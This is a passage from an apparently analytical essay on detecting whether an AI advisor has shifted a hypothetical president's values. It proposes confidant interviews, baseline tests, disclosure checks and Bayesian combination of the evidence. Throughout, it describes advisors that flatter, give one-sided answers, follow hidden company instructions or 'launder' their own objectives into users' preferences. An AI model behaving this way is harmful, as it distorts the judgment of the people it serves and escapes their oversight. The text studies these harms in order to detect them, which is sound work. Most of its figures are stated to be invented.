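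Owen (2014), in *Historic ‘toe-holders’ and time limits*, said that Roosevelt never developed hubris syndrome because he encouraged people to disagree with him. This is an interpretation, and testing it would require comparing Roosevelt with and without Howe. The years after Howe's death allow a rough comparison. Howe's biographer, Alfred Rollins, writes that Eleanor Roosevelt was convinced Howe might have helped her husband avoid failures such as the "purge", his attempt in 1938 to unseat conservative Democrats. But by then Roosevelt was also in his second term with a huge majority, which could help explain such failures. Time's *The Presidency*, reporting Howe's death, remarked that nobody would ever know whether he could have prevented the antagonism Roosevelt had aroused since Howe fell ill.

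There are also legends about Howe. Academi Wales' *Hubris*, a Welsh government booklet for public managers, credits him with talking Roosevelt out of packing the Supreme Court with sympathetic judges, but Howe died almost ten months before Roosevelt announced that plan in February 1937.

The best-documented warning from a confidant is Clementine Churchill's letter to her husband Winston on 27 June 1940, weeks after he became prime minister (full text in International Churchill Society, 2020). A devoted friend in his entourage had told her that colleagues and subordinates were coming to dislike his sarcastic and overbearing manner. The friend said that Churchill's private secretaries had agreed to put up with it and shrug, and that he was so contemptuous of suggestions at meetings that people might soon stop making any. Clementine wrote that she was astonished, but admitted that she had noticed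 a deterioration too, telling him "you are not so kind as you used to be."

No reply to Clementine's letter survives. The Churchills' daughter Mary guessed that the two of them talked and that he took it to heart, but nothing in the record shows whether the letter had any effect. It was also about how he treated people, not what he wanted. The letter is still a useful model for Lund, because it shows how such a warning can reach a leader. The friend saw Churchill at work, which Clementine mostly did not, and she could compare his behavior with what she had seen in more than thirty years of marriage. The friend took his warning to her, the one person close to Churchill who had no job to lose, and she reminded her husband that he could sack almost anyone.

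Owen says everyone he has talked to who was involved with Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair noticed a change after several years in power. If so, many people can see a leader change. But he was speaking after both had left office, when it is easy for people to think they had noticed a change at the time. He is also not neutral, since he co-founded a party that opposed Thatcher and believes Blair lied to him about Iraq's weapons.

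If Owen is right about hubris, power alone could explain a report that Lund has stopped listening to advice.

### A procedure for confidants

Lund could deliberately arrange what the Churchills had by luck. Before she starts using the advisor, she and the custodian of her baseline would name three to five confidants from different parts of her life. Her husband, a former law partner and an old friend from a rival party would make a better group than three aides who sit in the same meetings. At least one should owe her nothing, and at least one should not use the same AI system.

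Working alone, each confidant would then describe her values in writing. They would say what she would refuse to do in almost any circumstances and which goal she would give up last, with an example of each from her past. They would also predict her answers to a few forced trade-offs. The custodian should use these questions only with the confidants, in case one of them mentions a question to her.

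Lund answers the same questions herself, so the custodian can see how well each confidant knows her. Suppose she says she would accept detention without charge once it saved 60 lives. If her husband predicted 55 and the law partner predicted 200, the custodian should give the law partner's later predictions little weight.

Every six months, an interviewer would see each confidant separately. The order of the questions matters:

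1. The confidant predicts how Lund would answer the trade-offs today, without seeing their earlier predictions.
2. The confidant describes particular occasions, with dates, on which she surprised them.
3. Only then does the interviewer ask whether she has changed, and in which direction.

The interviewer should also ask about subjects on which Lund does not consult the advisor, and should not bring up AI. A confidant who dislikes the advisor might otherwise see its influence where there is none.

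Predictions can reveal a change that no confidant has noticed. Suppose Lund's threshold has fallen so gradually that her husband believes she hasn't changed. He now predicts 40, but the custodian has his earlier prediction of 55 in a sealed envelope.

The confidants would report to the custodian and never to Lund's office. Regular interviews make reporting easier, because answering a routine question feels less disloyal than asking for a private meeting to complain about a friend. A confidant who becomes worried between interviews should be able to ask for one. The custodian would tell Lund in general terms what the confidants had said, leaving out names and identifying incidents. With only three confidants, she might still guess who said what, so any who work for her would also need contracts that she cannot end because of what they reported.

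No government is known to have tried this. A leader might reasonably dislike having her friends questioned about her twice a year, so she needs to agree to it at the outset, as with the baseline comparisons.

### Three confidants with one opinion

Several confidants are more useful the more independently they judge. If three confidants each notice half of all cases of drift and judge independently, all three will miss 12.5 percent of cases (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), and at least one will notice the other 87.5 percent.

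Now suppose all three use Lund's advisor. This is *shared exposure*, in which the same advisor influences the people or systems watching for drift. If shared exposure makes their judgments identical, they all notice the same cases, so together they notice 50 percent, the same as one of them alone. If their judgments are identical in half of the cases and independent in the rest, they notice about 69 percent.

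More confidants also produce more false alarms. Suppose each one wrongly reports a change 10 percent of the time when Lund has not changed:

| Who has to report a change | Real cases noticed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The only confidant | 50% | 10% |
| Any one of three independent confidants | 87.5% | 27.1% |
| At least two of three independent confidants | 50% | 2.8% |
| Any number of three confidants with identical judgments | 50% | 10% |

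If the custodian acts whenever any confidant reports a change, four rounds of interviews over two years would produce at least one false alarm about 72 percent of the time, assuming errors in different rounds are unrelated. Requiring two reports lowers this to about 11 percent but misses half of the real cases. A single report therefore justifies a closer look, but little else.

Shared exposure to the advisor can also make each confidant less likely to notice drift. If the advisor has moved the confidants' own values towards order along with Lund's, she will seem as reasonable to them as she always did, and each may notice far fewer than half of the cases. Conversely, a husband who has drifted while Lund has not might base his prediction on his own new views and report a change that happened only in him. The interviewer should therefore ask the confidants for their own answers to the trade-offs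 at every round. If they have all moved in the same direction, their agreement that Lund is unchanged is weak evidence.

A confidant who uses an AI from another company is less exposed to the influence acting on the leader, though two companies' systems can share a bias. People's values can also shift together for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, three ministers who attend the same security briefings may all come to see detention as normal.

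### Why confidants miss drift or stay silent

People who see Lund every day may adapt to a slow change. Suppose her threshold for detention falls from 60 lives to 40 over two years. People notice only when it is at least 8 away from what they expect, and they adjust their expectation each time they meet her. Her husband never notices, because the threshold falls by less than 1 a month. An old friend who visits once a year finds it 10 lower at the next visit and notices. Real people also remember further back than their last meeting, so the difference would be smaller, but it is a reason to include someone who sees her rarely. Owen's account of Blair is an example. They met twice in Downing Street with their wives, and by the second meeting, in June 2002, Owen thought it was clear that Blair had decided on war.

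Many people around a leader depend on the leader's favour. Academi Wales warns that colleagues often flatter a hubristic leader because they are afraid to be honest, which isolates the leader further. But dependence does not always silence people, and a long history with the leader may do more than formal independence to keep them frank. A book review in The Washington Times (2010) describes Howe's "near slavish service" to the Roosevelts. He needed them for advancement and a sense of family, yet he told the president what he thought. The private secretaries who shrugged at Churchill's rudeness, by contrast, had known him in office for only a few weeks.

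A flattering AI advisor could make a leader less tolerant of frank people. If it praises Lund's reasoning, her law partner's objections may start to seem obtuse, and she may invite the law partner less often. The custodian could check for this by asking each confidant how many hours they have spent alone with her since the last interview. If the hours fall from ten to two, Lund may only be busy, but that confidant's predictions now rest on less evidence.

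Lund can also dismiss the people who notice a change. If she replaces the two aides who think she has changed, the third will sincerely report that she hasn't, and the new aides won't know what she was like before. When anyone leaves, the interviewer should therefore speak to them within a few weeks, and keep interviewing them for as long as they still meet her. Their earlier written descriptions of her remain valid even if they never speak to her again.

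Both former aides and people who stay may have grievances. A chief of staff who used to write the briefings that the AI now writes has an obvious reason to say that the AI has corrupted the president. The law partner may think any compromise on detention is a betrayal. Dated incidents help because the interviewer can check some of them with other witnesses. Specific predictions also help. A confidant with a grievance will tend to say that Lund has become worse on everything, including farming, while one who has noticed a real change should be able to say which issues it hasn't affected.

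### Rulers whose associates dare not speak

When a ruler imprisons critics, nobody can offer his confidants real protection, and owning a written description of his values would itself be dangerous. His wife and ministers may see clearly that he has changed and say nothing for decades.

Exiles, retired officials and defectors have seen the leader at close range and can talk about him, although most want to justify having served him or having left, and their knowledge goes out of date. Foreign leaders and ambassadors see him less often but in similar settings each time, and many write a dated account the same evening. A foreign ministry with ten years of such notes could look for changes in what he asks for, what he offers to give up and which subjects make him angry. However, the notes would describe how he presented himself to another state, and he may have wanted something quite different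 at home.

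## Drift that the leader endorses

Suppose that President Lund's husband, the custodian of her baseline and an auditor all tell her that she now gives liberty half the weight she used to, and that her advisor probably contributed to the change. She thinks about it for a week and replies that they are right about the change but wrong to worry. She says she held her old view before she was responsible for anyone's life, and has learned better in her two years in office. Her reasons are decent and sincere. This is *endorsed drift*, value drift that a person approves of after the change and defends with reasons. If she later disowned the change, it would be *regretted drift*.

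The baseline can reveal endorsed drift as well as any other kind, because it doesn't depend on how Lund feels about the change. The difficulty is deciding whether the change is of a kind to worry about, and it can be set out as an argument:

1. People who look for harmful influence usually rely on complaints, on regret, or on a conflict between what a person does and the values they state.
2. A leader who endorses her drift gives them none of these. She likes the advisor, regrets nothing, and makes decisions that match her new values.
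3. An observer therefore needs some other standard, and the obvious candidates are her old values and her new ones.
4. By her old values, any change in how she weighs her goals is a loss, even if she made it for excellent reasons.
5. By her new values, any change that succeeded is an improvement, even if someone planned it to exploit her.
6. She would sincerely approve of the change in either case, so her approval hardly helps.

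The fourth premise treats all moral learning as damage. A politician who grew up believing that women should not vote, and later changed his mind, became worse by his old standards. Few people accept that this change was damage. Lang points out that the law lets people revise their wills, divorce and withdraw consent, which would make little sense if only their original values counted. The premise is also slightly too strong, because Lund's old values may have included a wish to learn from experience, in which case her earlier self would have welcomed some changes.

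The fifth premise has a close parallel in the debate about nudges, ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any option. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it steers would judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes a person who prefers to stay childless until the government nudges him into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test, even though it pushed him towards something he didn't want and changed what he wanted. An advisor that changed Lund's values would pass the test for the same reason.

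Some invented figures illustrate the sixth premise. Suppose 95 percent of leaders who changed because of good arguments would endorse the change, and so would 90 percent of leaders whom an advisor had *captured*, meaning that something other than good reasons changed them. An observer who starts out thinking that capture and good argument are equally likely should lower the probability of capture from 50 to 49 percent if Lund endorses the change, and raise it to 67 percent if she disowns it. Observers should therefore listen for regret, but treat its absence as very weak evidence against capture.

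### What approval ratings reveal

Sharma and colleagues examined the largest body of evidence on approval, which consists of user ratings. Conversations with a marked potential for distortion received an above-average share of thumbs-up, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions.

The researchers also looked at conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs rated their conversations above average too. But users whose value judgments or actions had apparently been distorted rated theirs well below average.

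The low ratings partly reflect how the researchers found these cases, so they don't establish that people notice and dislike it when an AI distorts their values. The classifier looked for remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition," and people who write that are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. For false beliefs, the classifier could instead look for users who said they were convinced or acted on the belief, neither of which requires regret.

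The low ratings therefore come from users who regretted the drift. If a user had been pleased to take on Claude's priorities, the conversation would have counted at most as having potential for distortion, and users rated conversations in that group highly. An analyst who searched for value drift using low ratings would find the people who already knew something was wrong.

The users with false beliefs are probably the best available guide to what endorsed drift would look like. Most expressed continued belief, not regret. Some had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements, and some had lost money. An outsider can say that these users were mistaken because no conspiracy existed, but no comparable fact would show that the new weight Lund gives to liberty is mistaken.

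The ratings don't show that people enjoy being influenced. Users rated whole conversations, which they may have liked for other reasons, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. The data also include only users who chose to leave a rating.

Developers can't rely on training to remove the problem, either. Sharma and colleagues built 360 test prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment. They generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and had a preference model, which scores answers for use in training, pick the best. The share of chosen answers that took over the user's judgment changed little when the model had more answers to pick from.

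### Whose judgment should count

Philosophers have long argued about what makes a desire a person's own. Their theories matter here only for what they imply an observer should look for.

Harry Frankfurt holds, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if they want it to move them. An addict who wants a drug but wishes he didn't is at odds with himself. Lund would show the same conflict if she signed the detention bill while disliking the person she has become. Endorsed drift doesn't produce this conflict because, as Pettigrew (2021) explains in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, people's preferences about their preferences often change in tandem with the preferences themselves. But there may sometimes be a delay. If Lund's decisions hardened some months before her picture of who she wants to be changed, she would be uneasy in between. Nobody has measured such a delay, but an interviewer can easily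 check for it by asking Lund at each follow-up whether she would like to care more or less about liberty than she does.

John Christman judges a desire by how it developed. He considers it a person's own if they did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had they been paying attention, as long as the process didn't also damage their ability to reflect. To apply this test, an observer would show Lund how the change came about and watch how she reacts. The condition about reflection is the weak point, because an advisor could leave her reasoning intact and still change which facts strike her as relevant. She would then see nothing to object to in the history of the change.

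Alfred Mele imagines brainwashers who secretly give an easygoing professor the values of a workaholic colleague. Afterwards the two professors want the same things and endorse them equally, but only the colleague developed those values through her own judgment. An observer could not tell them apart by asking about their present values, and would have to study how each came to hold them. An auditor reading Lund's log would likewise look for influence that bypassed Lund's judgment, such as praise or repetition. This is harder than in Mele's story, because nearly every answer from an advisor contains reasons that Lund can weigh. Any bypassing would lie in the reasons the advisor left out, and an auditor could detect that pattern only by examining hundreds of answers.

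Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, summarizes L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way and also change their point of view. If Lund has sat with the families of people killed in an attack, the civil rights lawyer she used to be may not be qualified to judge what she learned. Reading an advisor's paragraph about grieving families is much less likely to be such an experience. An observer would ask what she has lived through and whether her scores moved afterwards. But the observer shouldn't insist on a single turning point, because some transformations happen gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives love as an example.

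In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), Paul and Sunstein argue that people's own later judgment can't settle some life-changing choices, because they might be happy whichever option they chose. This suggests that an observer could ask whether Lund would have been just as content if her values had moved in the opposite direction.

An obvious repair is to require approval both before and after the change. Pettigrew considers this for nudges and argues that it fails too. For Lund, it would bring back much of the trouble with the fourth premise, since her old self could veto anything she had not yet learned to appreciate. Pettigrew's preferred approach to decisions that change a person's values is to average the values of a person's past, present and future selves, giving each some weight. In the earlier arithmetic, the bill was worth −2 units of order to the original Lund (four gained, six lost)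 and is worth +1 to the present one (four gained, three lost). If *w* is the share of the weight that goes to her present self, and her future selves are left out for simplicity, then

value of the bill = w × 1 + (1 − w) × (−2) = 3w − 2

Lund should sign the bill only if her present self gets more than two-thirds of the weight. To apply this, an observer would need to know how strongly she held her values at both times, not just which way she would have decided. However, the more the advisor strengthens her new values, the more they count in the average. If it had made her so keen on order that the bill was worth +5 to her, the average would favor signing even with equal weights.

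### A patient with an off switch

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) describes a patient who could judge an altered state of mind from outside it. The 62-year-old man had advanced Parkinson's disease and had received deep brain stimulation, a current from implanted electrodes, for three years. The stimulation relieved his symptoms but made him manic. He behaved chaotically, became megalomaniac and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabilizer did not help. Adjusting the current restored his judgment but left him bedridden, and no setting relieved his symptoms without making him manic.

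While the stimulation was off, the doctors considered him competent and let him choose between a nursing home, where he would have a clear mind, and a psychiatric ward, where he would be manic but able to move. He chose the ward and entered it under a legal commitment.

The man's approval of his mania counted because he gave it while free of the stimulation's influence, even though he was approving a state in which he would lose his judgment. The same approval given while manic would have counted for little. His reasons for approving are uncertain. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer has suggested that he may have felt more authentic with the stimulation on, but *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* objects that this is speculation, not based on anything he said.

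Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, propose making such checks routine by having doctors offer patients with a stimulator the chance to make important treatment decisions twice, once with it on and once with it off. They invent a patient, Ruth, whose stimulator lowers her mood. She turns down a demanding cancer operation when the stimulator is on but feels able to face the operation when it is off. She is legally competent both times, so her case is closer to Lund's than the manic man's was.

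If the answers conflict, Meier and D'Sa see five options. Doctors could follow the answer from the patient's usual state, the latest answer or the earliest one. They could also show the patient the reasons she gave in the other state, or redesign the treatments until she chooses the same one in both states. Meier and D'Sa don't choose among these options, because that would require a theory of which self is authentic. Even Ruth can't compare her two sets of reasons from a neutral position, since her stimulator is always either on or off.

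Lund's position is worse because her advisor's influence may last for months after she stops using it, whereas the main effects of stimulation fade within hours at most. Meier and D'Sa themselves consider the double check unworkable for treatments such as electroconvulsive therapy, whose effects outlast the session. They also warn that some changes may become permanent after long use of a stimulator.

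The doctors also had a reason to trust one version of their patient over the other. Under English law, for example, competence depends on whether a patient can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. A manic patient may fail that test. Lund would pass it easily both before and after her values changed, so competence is no reason to prefer either version of her. The nearest equivalent to the patient with his stimulator off is the sealed interview from before she used the advisor, but nobody can question that earlier Lund about a new bill.

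### Would an opposite advisor have moved her as easily?

If an advisor that favoured liberty would have moved Lund just as far the other way, the direction of her change came from the advisor, not the merits of the case. Teng and colleagues steered moral ratings in both directions, but they didn't steer the same people both ways on the same case.

Nobody can rerun Lund's two years, so researchers would have to experiment on other people. They might recruit officials whose values resemble her original ones, give half of them an advisor that leans towards order and the other half one that leans towards liberty, and repeat her trade-off questions after several months. They could tell the officials that the advisors were slanted, since warnings did not reduce the shift in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments.

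If the first group moves 0.5 points towards order and the second moves 0.5 towards liberty, the advisor's slant determined all of the movement. If the second group instead moves only 0.1 towards liberty, the average movement is 0.2 towards order, and the choice of advisor shifts each group 0.3 from that average. Something besides the slant is then moving people towards order. The case for order may be stronger, but fear may also persuade people more easily than principle does, so an unequal result doesn't prove that order has the better case.

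The strongest objection is that most of a person's convictions would fail this test. If Lund took up civil rights law because of an inspiring professor, an equally gifted professor of criminal law might have made her a prosecutor, and she would have endorsed that career too. Kanwal and Tran note that schools and other institutions deliberately shape values such as fairness and tolerance. A value that depended on who happened to teach it can still be good, and can still be the person's own.

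A third group would partly answer this objection. Its members would use both advisors for the same length of time and so hear the best case for each side. If their values ended up close to Lund's current ones, a fuller hearing would probably have led her to the same values, even if her own advisor was one-sided. If their values stayed close to her original ones, it seems more likely that she changed because she heard mostly one side. The result would still be an average across officials, and Lund may differ from that average.

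### Who gains from the change?

Another approach is to look at who benefits from the influence. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots that adapt to their users, argues that whether influence is manipulation depends on whose interests it serves, so detecting influence is not enough to establish manipulation. It accepts influence that serves the user's own goals, is transparent and lets the user make an informed refusal. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes the opposite case as preference laundering. Over many interactions, a system's objectives become part of what the user wants, after which the system appears only to be doing as the user wishes.

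To check for this, a reviewer who has not seen Lund's follow-up scores would mark which of the twelve trade-offs in her baseline matter to the company behind the advisor. These might be AI regulation against economic growth, privacy against the use of public data, and competition against national champions. Suppose the reviewer marks these three, and they turn out to be the only three whose scores changed. If every score had been equally likely to change, the chance of this would be 1 in 220, and it would be lower still if all three had moved in the company's favour. The real chance would be higher, because these subjects are related and a president who rethinks one may well rethink the others.

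However, the reviewer has to choose between Lund's old goals and her new ones to decide whether the influence served her own goals, and this test was supposed to avoid that choice. The advisor served her present goals very well. The test therefore works only for the company's interests, which don't depend on what Lund wants.

A change in a leader's values can benefit the company and still be right. A president who learns how many patients die waiting for a diagnosis may come to care more about medical innovation, and a company that sells medical AI will profit. Drift can also be harmful without following anyone's interests. Flattery may keep Lund using the product whichever way her values move, so the company gains without any pattern in her scores that points to it. A suspicious pattern is a good reason to check the log for hidden instructions, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that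 the drift is harmless.

### Does it survive disclosure and time away?

A change that rests on good reasons should survive full knowledge of how it came about. Lund's procedure can borrow Meier and D'Sa's method of confronting patients with their other answers. She would stop using the advisor for some months, then answer the trade-off questions again, explaining her answers. The interviewer would show her the original record, including the reasons she gave at the time, only after that. The auditor would also tell her how often the advisor had favoured each side, which options it had left out, any instructions from the company, and how unrelated models answered the same questions. Lund would then say whether she still stood by her new values.

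If she said no, the drift would become regretted drift, and she could begin to deal with it herself. If she said yes, the observer would learn much less, because a captured leader may well give the same answer. Influence can persist without further contact, and she would judge the disclosure by her new values. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most users who had adopted false beliefs kept them. Meier and D'Sa add that patients often can't separate the effects of stimulation from their own reasoning, because both blend into one coherent account of their decisions.

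The test can also lead a leader to reject a well-founded change in her views. Pettigrew mentions that people who learn that someone has nudged them may do the opposite out of contrariness. A proud president who hears that software has changed her mind might renounce a view she had good reason to adopt, especially if she expects the story to leak.

How Lund answers her old reasons may be more informative than whether she still agrees with them. In her first interview, she said that the state must not lock up people it cannot charge. The interviewer could ask her to make the best case for that view before she sees the record, then give her old and new arguments to civil liberties lawyers who don't know which is which. If the new argument is as good as the old one, she has probably considered the view and rejected it. If she can produce only a caricature, she may have stopped understanding the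 argument without ever answering it. But a former lawyer can argue well for positions she no longer finds at all convincing, so a good argument should not be given too much weight.

### Did it follow a route she had approved?

The last test uses the meta-preferences that Lund recorded with her baseline, in particular which ways of changing her mind she said she would accept. Franklin and colleagues cite one reason to care about how preferences change: subliminal influence, unlike deliberate learning, leaves people unable to understand why they want what they want.

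This approach avoids the choice between old and new values better than the others do. Lund's earlier self judges how her values change rather than what they become, so she can approve of a change even if she would have rejected the new values. Her present self can't approve the process after the fact, because the statement is already in the custodian's safe.

A promise to be open to good arguments would be useless, since a captured president also believes that the arguments were good. The statement needs conditions that someone else can check:

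| What Lund writes in advance | What an auditor checks |
|---|---|
| I am willing to change after meeting people whom a policy affects | Whether her scores moved after such meetings, using her diary |
| I don't want to change because I heard one side far more often | How many answers on the subject favoured each side |
| I don't want praise to move me | Whether the advisor praised her more when she favoured order |
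| Before acting on a new view, I want to hear its best opponent in person | Whether that meeting took place before she signed |

People would write different statements. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that argues for a position and tries to influence its users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others feared bias from designers, companies, governments or religious bodies. Some respondents also attached conditions to their preferences, such as ruling out a behaviour unless the user asks for it. Lund might likewise reject persuasion in general but welcome it when she has asked for arguments against her view.

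Psychiatric self-binding directives are a partial model for Lund's statement. Some people with bipolar disorder use them to tell doctors in advance to treat them during a future manic episode, even if they refuse at the time. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* treats loss of the capacity to decide about treatment as a necessary condition for enforcing such a directive. Lund never loses her capacity, so nobody would be entitled to enforce her statement against her. At most, a breach could be grounds for a review. The paper also warns that clinicians might put undue pressure on patients who are writing a directive, although it doesn't treat this as a reason to refuse them the option. Lund should therefore write her statement without help from the advisor or the company that sells it.

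The strongest objection is that a statement about routes also comes from the old Lund, so following it lets the president of two years ago decide how the president of today may learn. Pettigrew has a similar worry about theories that require people to stick to their earlier plans, and asks why "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control. Lund might have written that she would never change her mind while grieving after an attack, and then, in her grief, understood something she had been too comfortable to see. Franklin and colleagues note that some people feel their truest preferences emerge in emotional moments. They also think that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

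Letting her amend the statement would solve part of this problem. She could amend it at any time, but each amendment would take effect six months later, and the custodian would keep every version. A president who had learned something would lose little by waiting. But a slow drift could still change her meta-preferences first and her values afterwards, so that every step complied with the version in force. The auditor should therefore also compare any change in her values with the original statement.

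### Bias towards the status quo

A more general objection is that anyone who looks for drift asks the leader to justify changing but not staying the same. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, collect evidence that people favour whatever they already have. In one study, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had very reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred to keep it and 5.7 percent preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3 percent preferred to keep their less reliable service and 5.8 percent preferred the more reliable one.

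Bostrom and Ord's remedy is to imagine the opposite change. Lund originally valued a unit of liberty at three units of order and now values it at one and a half. A reviewer who thinks the fall is bad should consider a rise to six. If that seems bad too, the reviewer has to explain why three is the best value, since most possible values aren't. A reviewer who can't explain this may prefer Lund's original values simply because they are familiar.

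The reviewer can reasonably reply that changing a president's priorities midway is disruptive, because courts, police and allies have planned around the old ones, and that the change might turn out much worse than expected. Bostrom and Ord accept that both kinds of reason can sometimes justify keeping things as they are. A better reply is that the reviewer never claimed that three was the best weight, only that voters elected a president who held it and did not elect her advisor. Bostrom and Ord's test concerns whether a change has good consequences, and they largely set aside the idea that how a situation came about can matter in itself. The reviewer can therefore still object to how the president's priorities changed, or to the lack of a mandate for the change. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they overlooked one way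 of meeting its burden of proof.

The test is still useful for checking the reviewers. The custodian could give some of them Lund's real file and others a copy in which the weight she gives liberty rose by the same proportion, with the advisor's answers and her reasons altered to match. If reviewers object to the fall but not to the rise, they are judging her politics. A third version could describe a president whose weight on liberty stayed at three through two years of attacks and briefings, while a flattering advisor told her every day she had been right all along. Her values would not have drifted, but without the advisor they might have changed for good reasons. Reviewers who approve that file without question are treating stability as proof that the advisor had no influence.

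## Combining the evidence and responding to an alarm

Every method described so far misses some real drift and raises some false alarms. The custodian of President Lund's file therefore has to judge what the results mean together, and someone has to decide how to respond.

### Why one alarm is weak

Bayes' rule tells an observer how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. The figures used here to illustrate it are invented, because nobody has measured them for leaders. Suppose that 5 percent of leaders with an AI advisor have drifted because of it. A test catches 80 percent of those leaders but also flags 10 percent of the rest. Among 1,000 leaders, 50 have drifted and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 950, so the probability that a flagged leader has drifted is only about 30 percent:

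40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 0.30

A leader flagged by the test has a less than 50 percent chance of having drifted, even though the test flags 80 percent of leaders who have. Leaders who haven't drifted are so much more common that the tenth of them flagged by mistake outnumber all the real cases.

Now suppose there is a second test of the same quality, whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. It would flag 32 of the 40 real cases and 9.5 of the 95 false ones, so if it also flags the leader, the probability rises to about 77 percent. If it does not, the probability falls to about 9 percent.

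The starting estimate of how common drift is matters as much as the tests. Two independent flags give a 39 percent probability of drift if 1 percent of advised leaders have drifted, and a 94 percent probability if 20 percent have.

Two tests are rarely independent. As *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains, when one test depends positively on another, it catches more of the cases that the other has already caught and fewer of those that the other missed. The same happens with false alarms. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* expresses the joint accuracy of two tests through the correlation between their results, taken separately among people who have the condition and people who don't. With the invented figures and the same correlation in both groups, the results are:

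| Correlation between the tests | Drifted leaders flagged twice | Other leaders flagged twice | Probability of drift after two flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 1% | 77% |
| 0.34 | 69% | 4% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 5.5% | 41% |
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 30% |

Correlation between the tests does harm mainly by making double false alarms more common. A correlation of 0.5 makes them more than five times as common, while double catches rise only from 64 to 72 percent. A correlation of about 0.34 is realistic for medical tests, since *Diagnostic performance analysis for diabetic cardiovascular autonomic neuropathy* estimated that level between two tests for damage to the nerves that control the heart.

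*Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* describes how doctors can check whether two tests are independent when they know who has the disease. Nobody has a list of leaders known to have drifted, so Lund's custodian can only look for reasons the results might agree. One is shared exposure to the advisor. Another is a bombing, which is harder to deal with because it may really have changed Lund. Her test scores and her husband's judgment would then both correctly indicate that she had changed, but their agreement wouldn't prove that the advisor was responsible.

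### Four results about one president

Suppose a bomb kills forty people in Lund's capital during her second year with the advisor. At the end of that year, the custodian has a result from each method.

**The baseline has changed.** Lund would once have accepted detention without charge if it saved 60 lives, and now accepts it if it saves 30. The difference is too large to attribute to chance under the reliable change index, so her values have probably changed, but the bombing, two years of intelligence briefings and the experience of office could all explain why.

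**Her choices are similar with and without the advisor.** For each of 40 surveillance warrants, an official tossed a coin to decide whether she could consult the advisor. Since her decisions were similar either way, she probably isn't just deferring to its recommendations, although a trial this small could miss a moderate effect. The result doesn't rule out lasting drift caused by the advisor, which would affect both sets of decisions.

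**The log is one-sided.** The advisor favoured order more often than unrelated models did when the auditor asked them the same questions. The leader was therefore exposed to a slant, but she may have ignored it. The advisor may also have been matching her views, if she was already taking a harder line when she wrote to it after the bombing.

**Her confidants are divided.** Her husband's predictions of her answers have moved towards order. An old friend from a rival party sees no change, and her former law partner says she has betrayed everything she stood for, including on farming. The husband's predictions are some evidence that the change is visible outside the interviews. But he can't tell whether the bomb or the advisor caused it, and he may have expected her to harden because he lived through the same attack.

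Research on values suggests that the bombing may have caused much of the fall in Lund's liberty score. In *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, Pop and David (2026) pooled 35 studies that measured values before and after events such as war, emigration or a course of education. In studies of war and terrorism, the group of values that includes security, tradition and conformity moved by 0.94 standard deviations. If Lund's liberty score responded as strongly, the bombing would explain nearly two-thirds of its fall of 1.5 standard deviations. But the estimate is based on only three samples, which mix children and adults. Pop and David also report positive averages for values that should move in opposite directions, so their figures may show the size of the changes but not their direction.

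*Values Following a Major Terrorist Incident* compared matched groups of Finnish students before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Adolescents surveyed the day after the attacks cared more about security than similar students had before, but in later groups that concern had fallen back towards its earlier level. If Lund's score also returns towards its earlier level within some months, the bombing is the likelier explanation. If it doesn't, the cause remains uncertain, because Lund, unlike the Finnish students, hears about new plots every morning.

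A recession could also have changed her values. *Changes in Young Europeans' Values During the Global Financial Crisis* found that security and tradition became more important to young people after 2008, while self-direction became less important. The importance of power rose in countries that spent little on welfare and fell in countries that spent a lot. So even when an event affects several countries at once, subtracting the average change in other leaders may not remove its effect on Lund.

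The custodian can weigh these explanations using Bayes' rule. Suppose that, given the bombing, the custodian initially thinks there is a 75 percent chance that Lund has not changed in any lasting way, a 20 percent chance that events alone have changed her, and a 5 percent chance that the advisor has contributed to a change. The middle columns of the table give invented probabilities for each result under each explanation.

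| Result | If nothing lasting changed | If events alone changed her | If the advisor contributed | Running probability that the advisor contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed baseline | 5% | 80% | 80% | 17% |
| Similar choices with and without the advisor | 90% | 90% | 60% | 12% |
| One-sided log | 20% | 30% | 70% | 25% |
| Divided confidants | 30% | 50% | 50% | 26% |

After all four results, there is a 67 percent chance that events alone changed Lund, a 26 percent chance that the advisor contributed and a 6 percent chance that nothing lasting has changed. The custodian can be fairly sure that she has changed but should still think the advisor probably had no part in it. (The calculation treats the four results as independent once the explanation is fixed, which flatters them.)

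More evidence of the same sort would help little. A fourth confidant who says that Lund has hardened would make it more likely that Lund has changed, but would not help show whether the advisor contributed to the change. The custodian should look for evidence that the bombing would not explain. Suppose that Lund has also moved towards order on press law, that the log leans the same way on that subject, and that nobody has blamed the press for the attack. If the chance of this is 50 percent when the advisor contributed and 10 percent otherwise, the probability that it contributed rises from 26 to 64 percent.

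### Matching the response to the evidence

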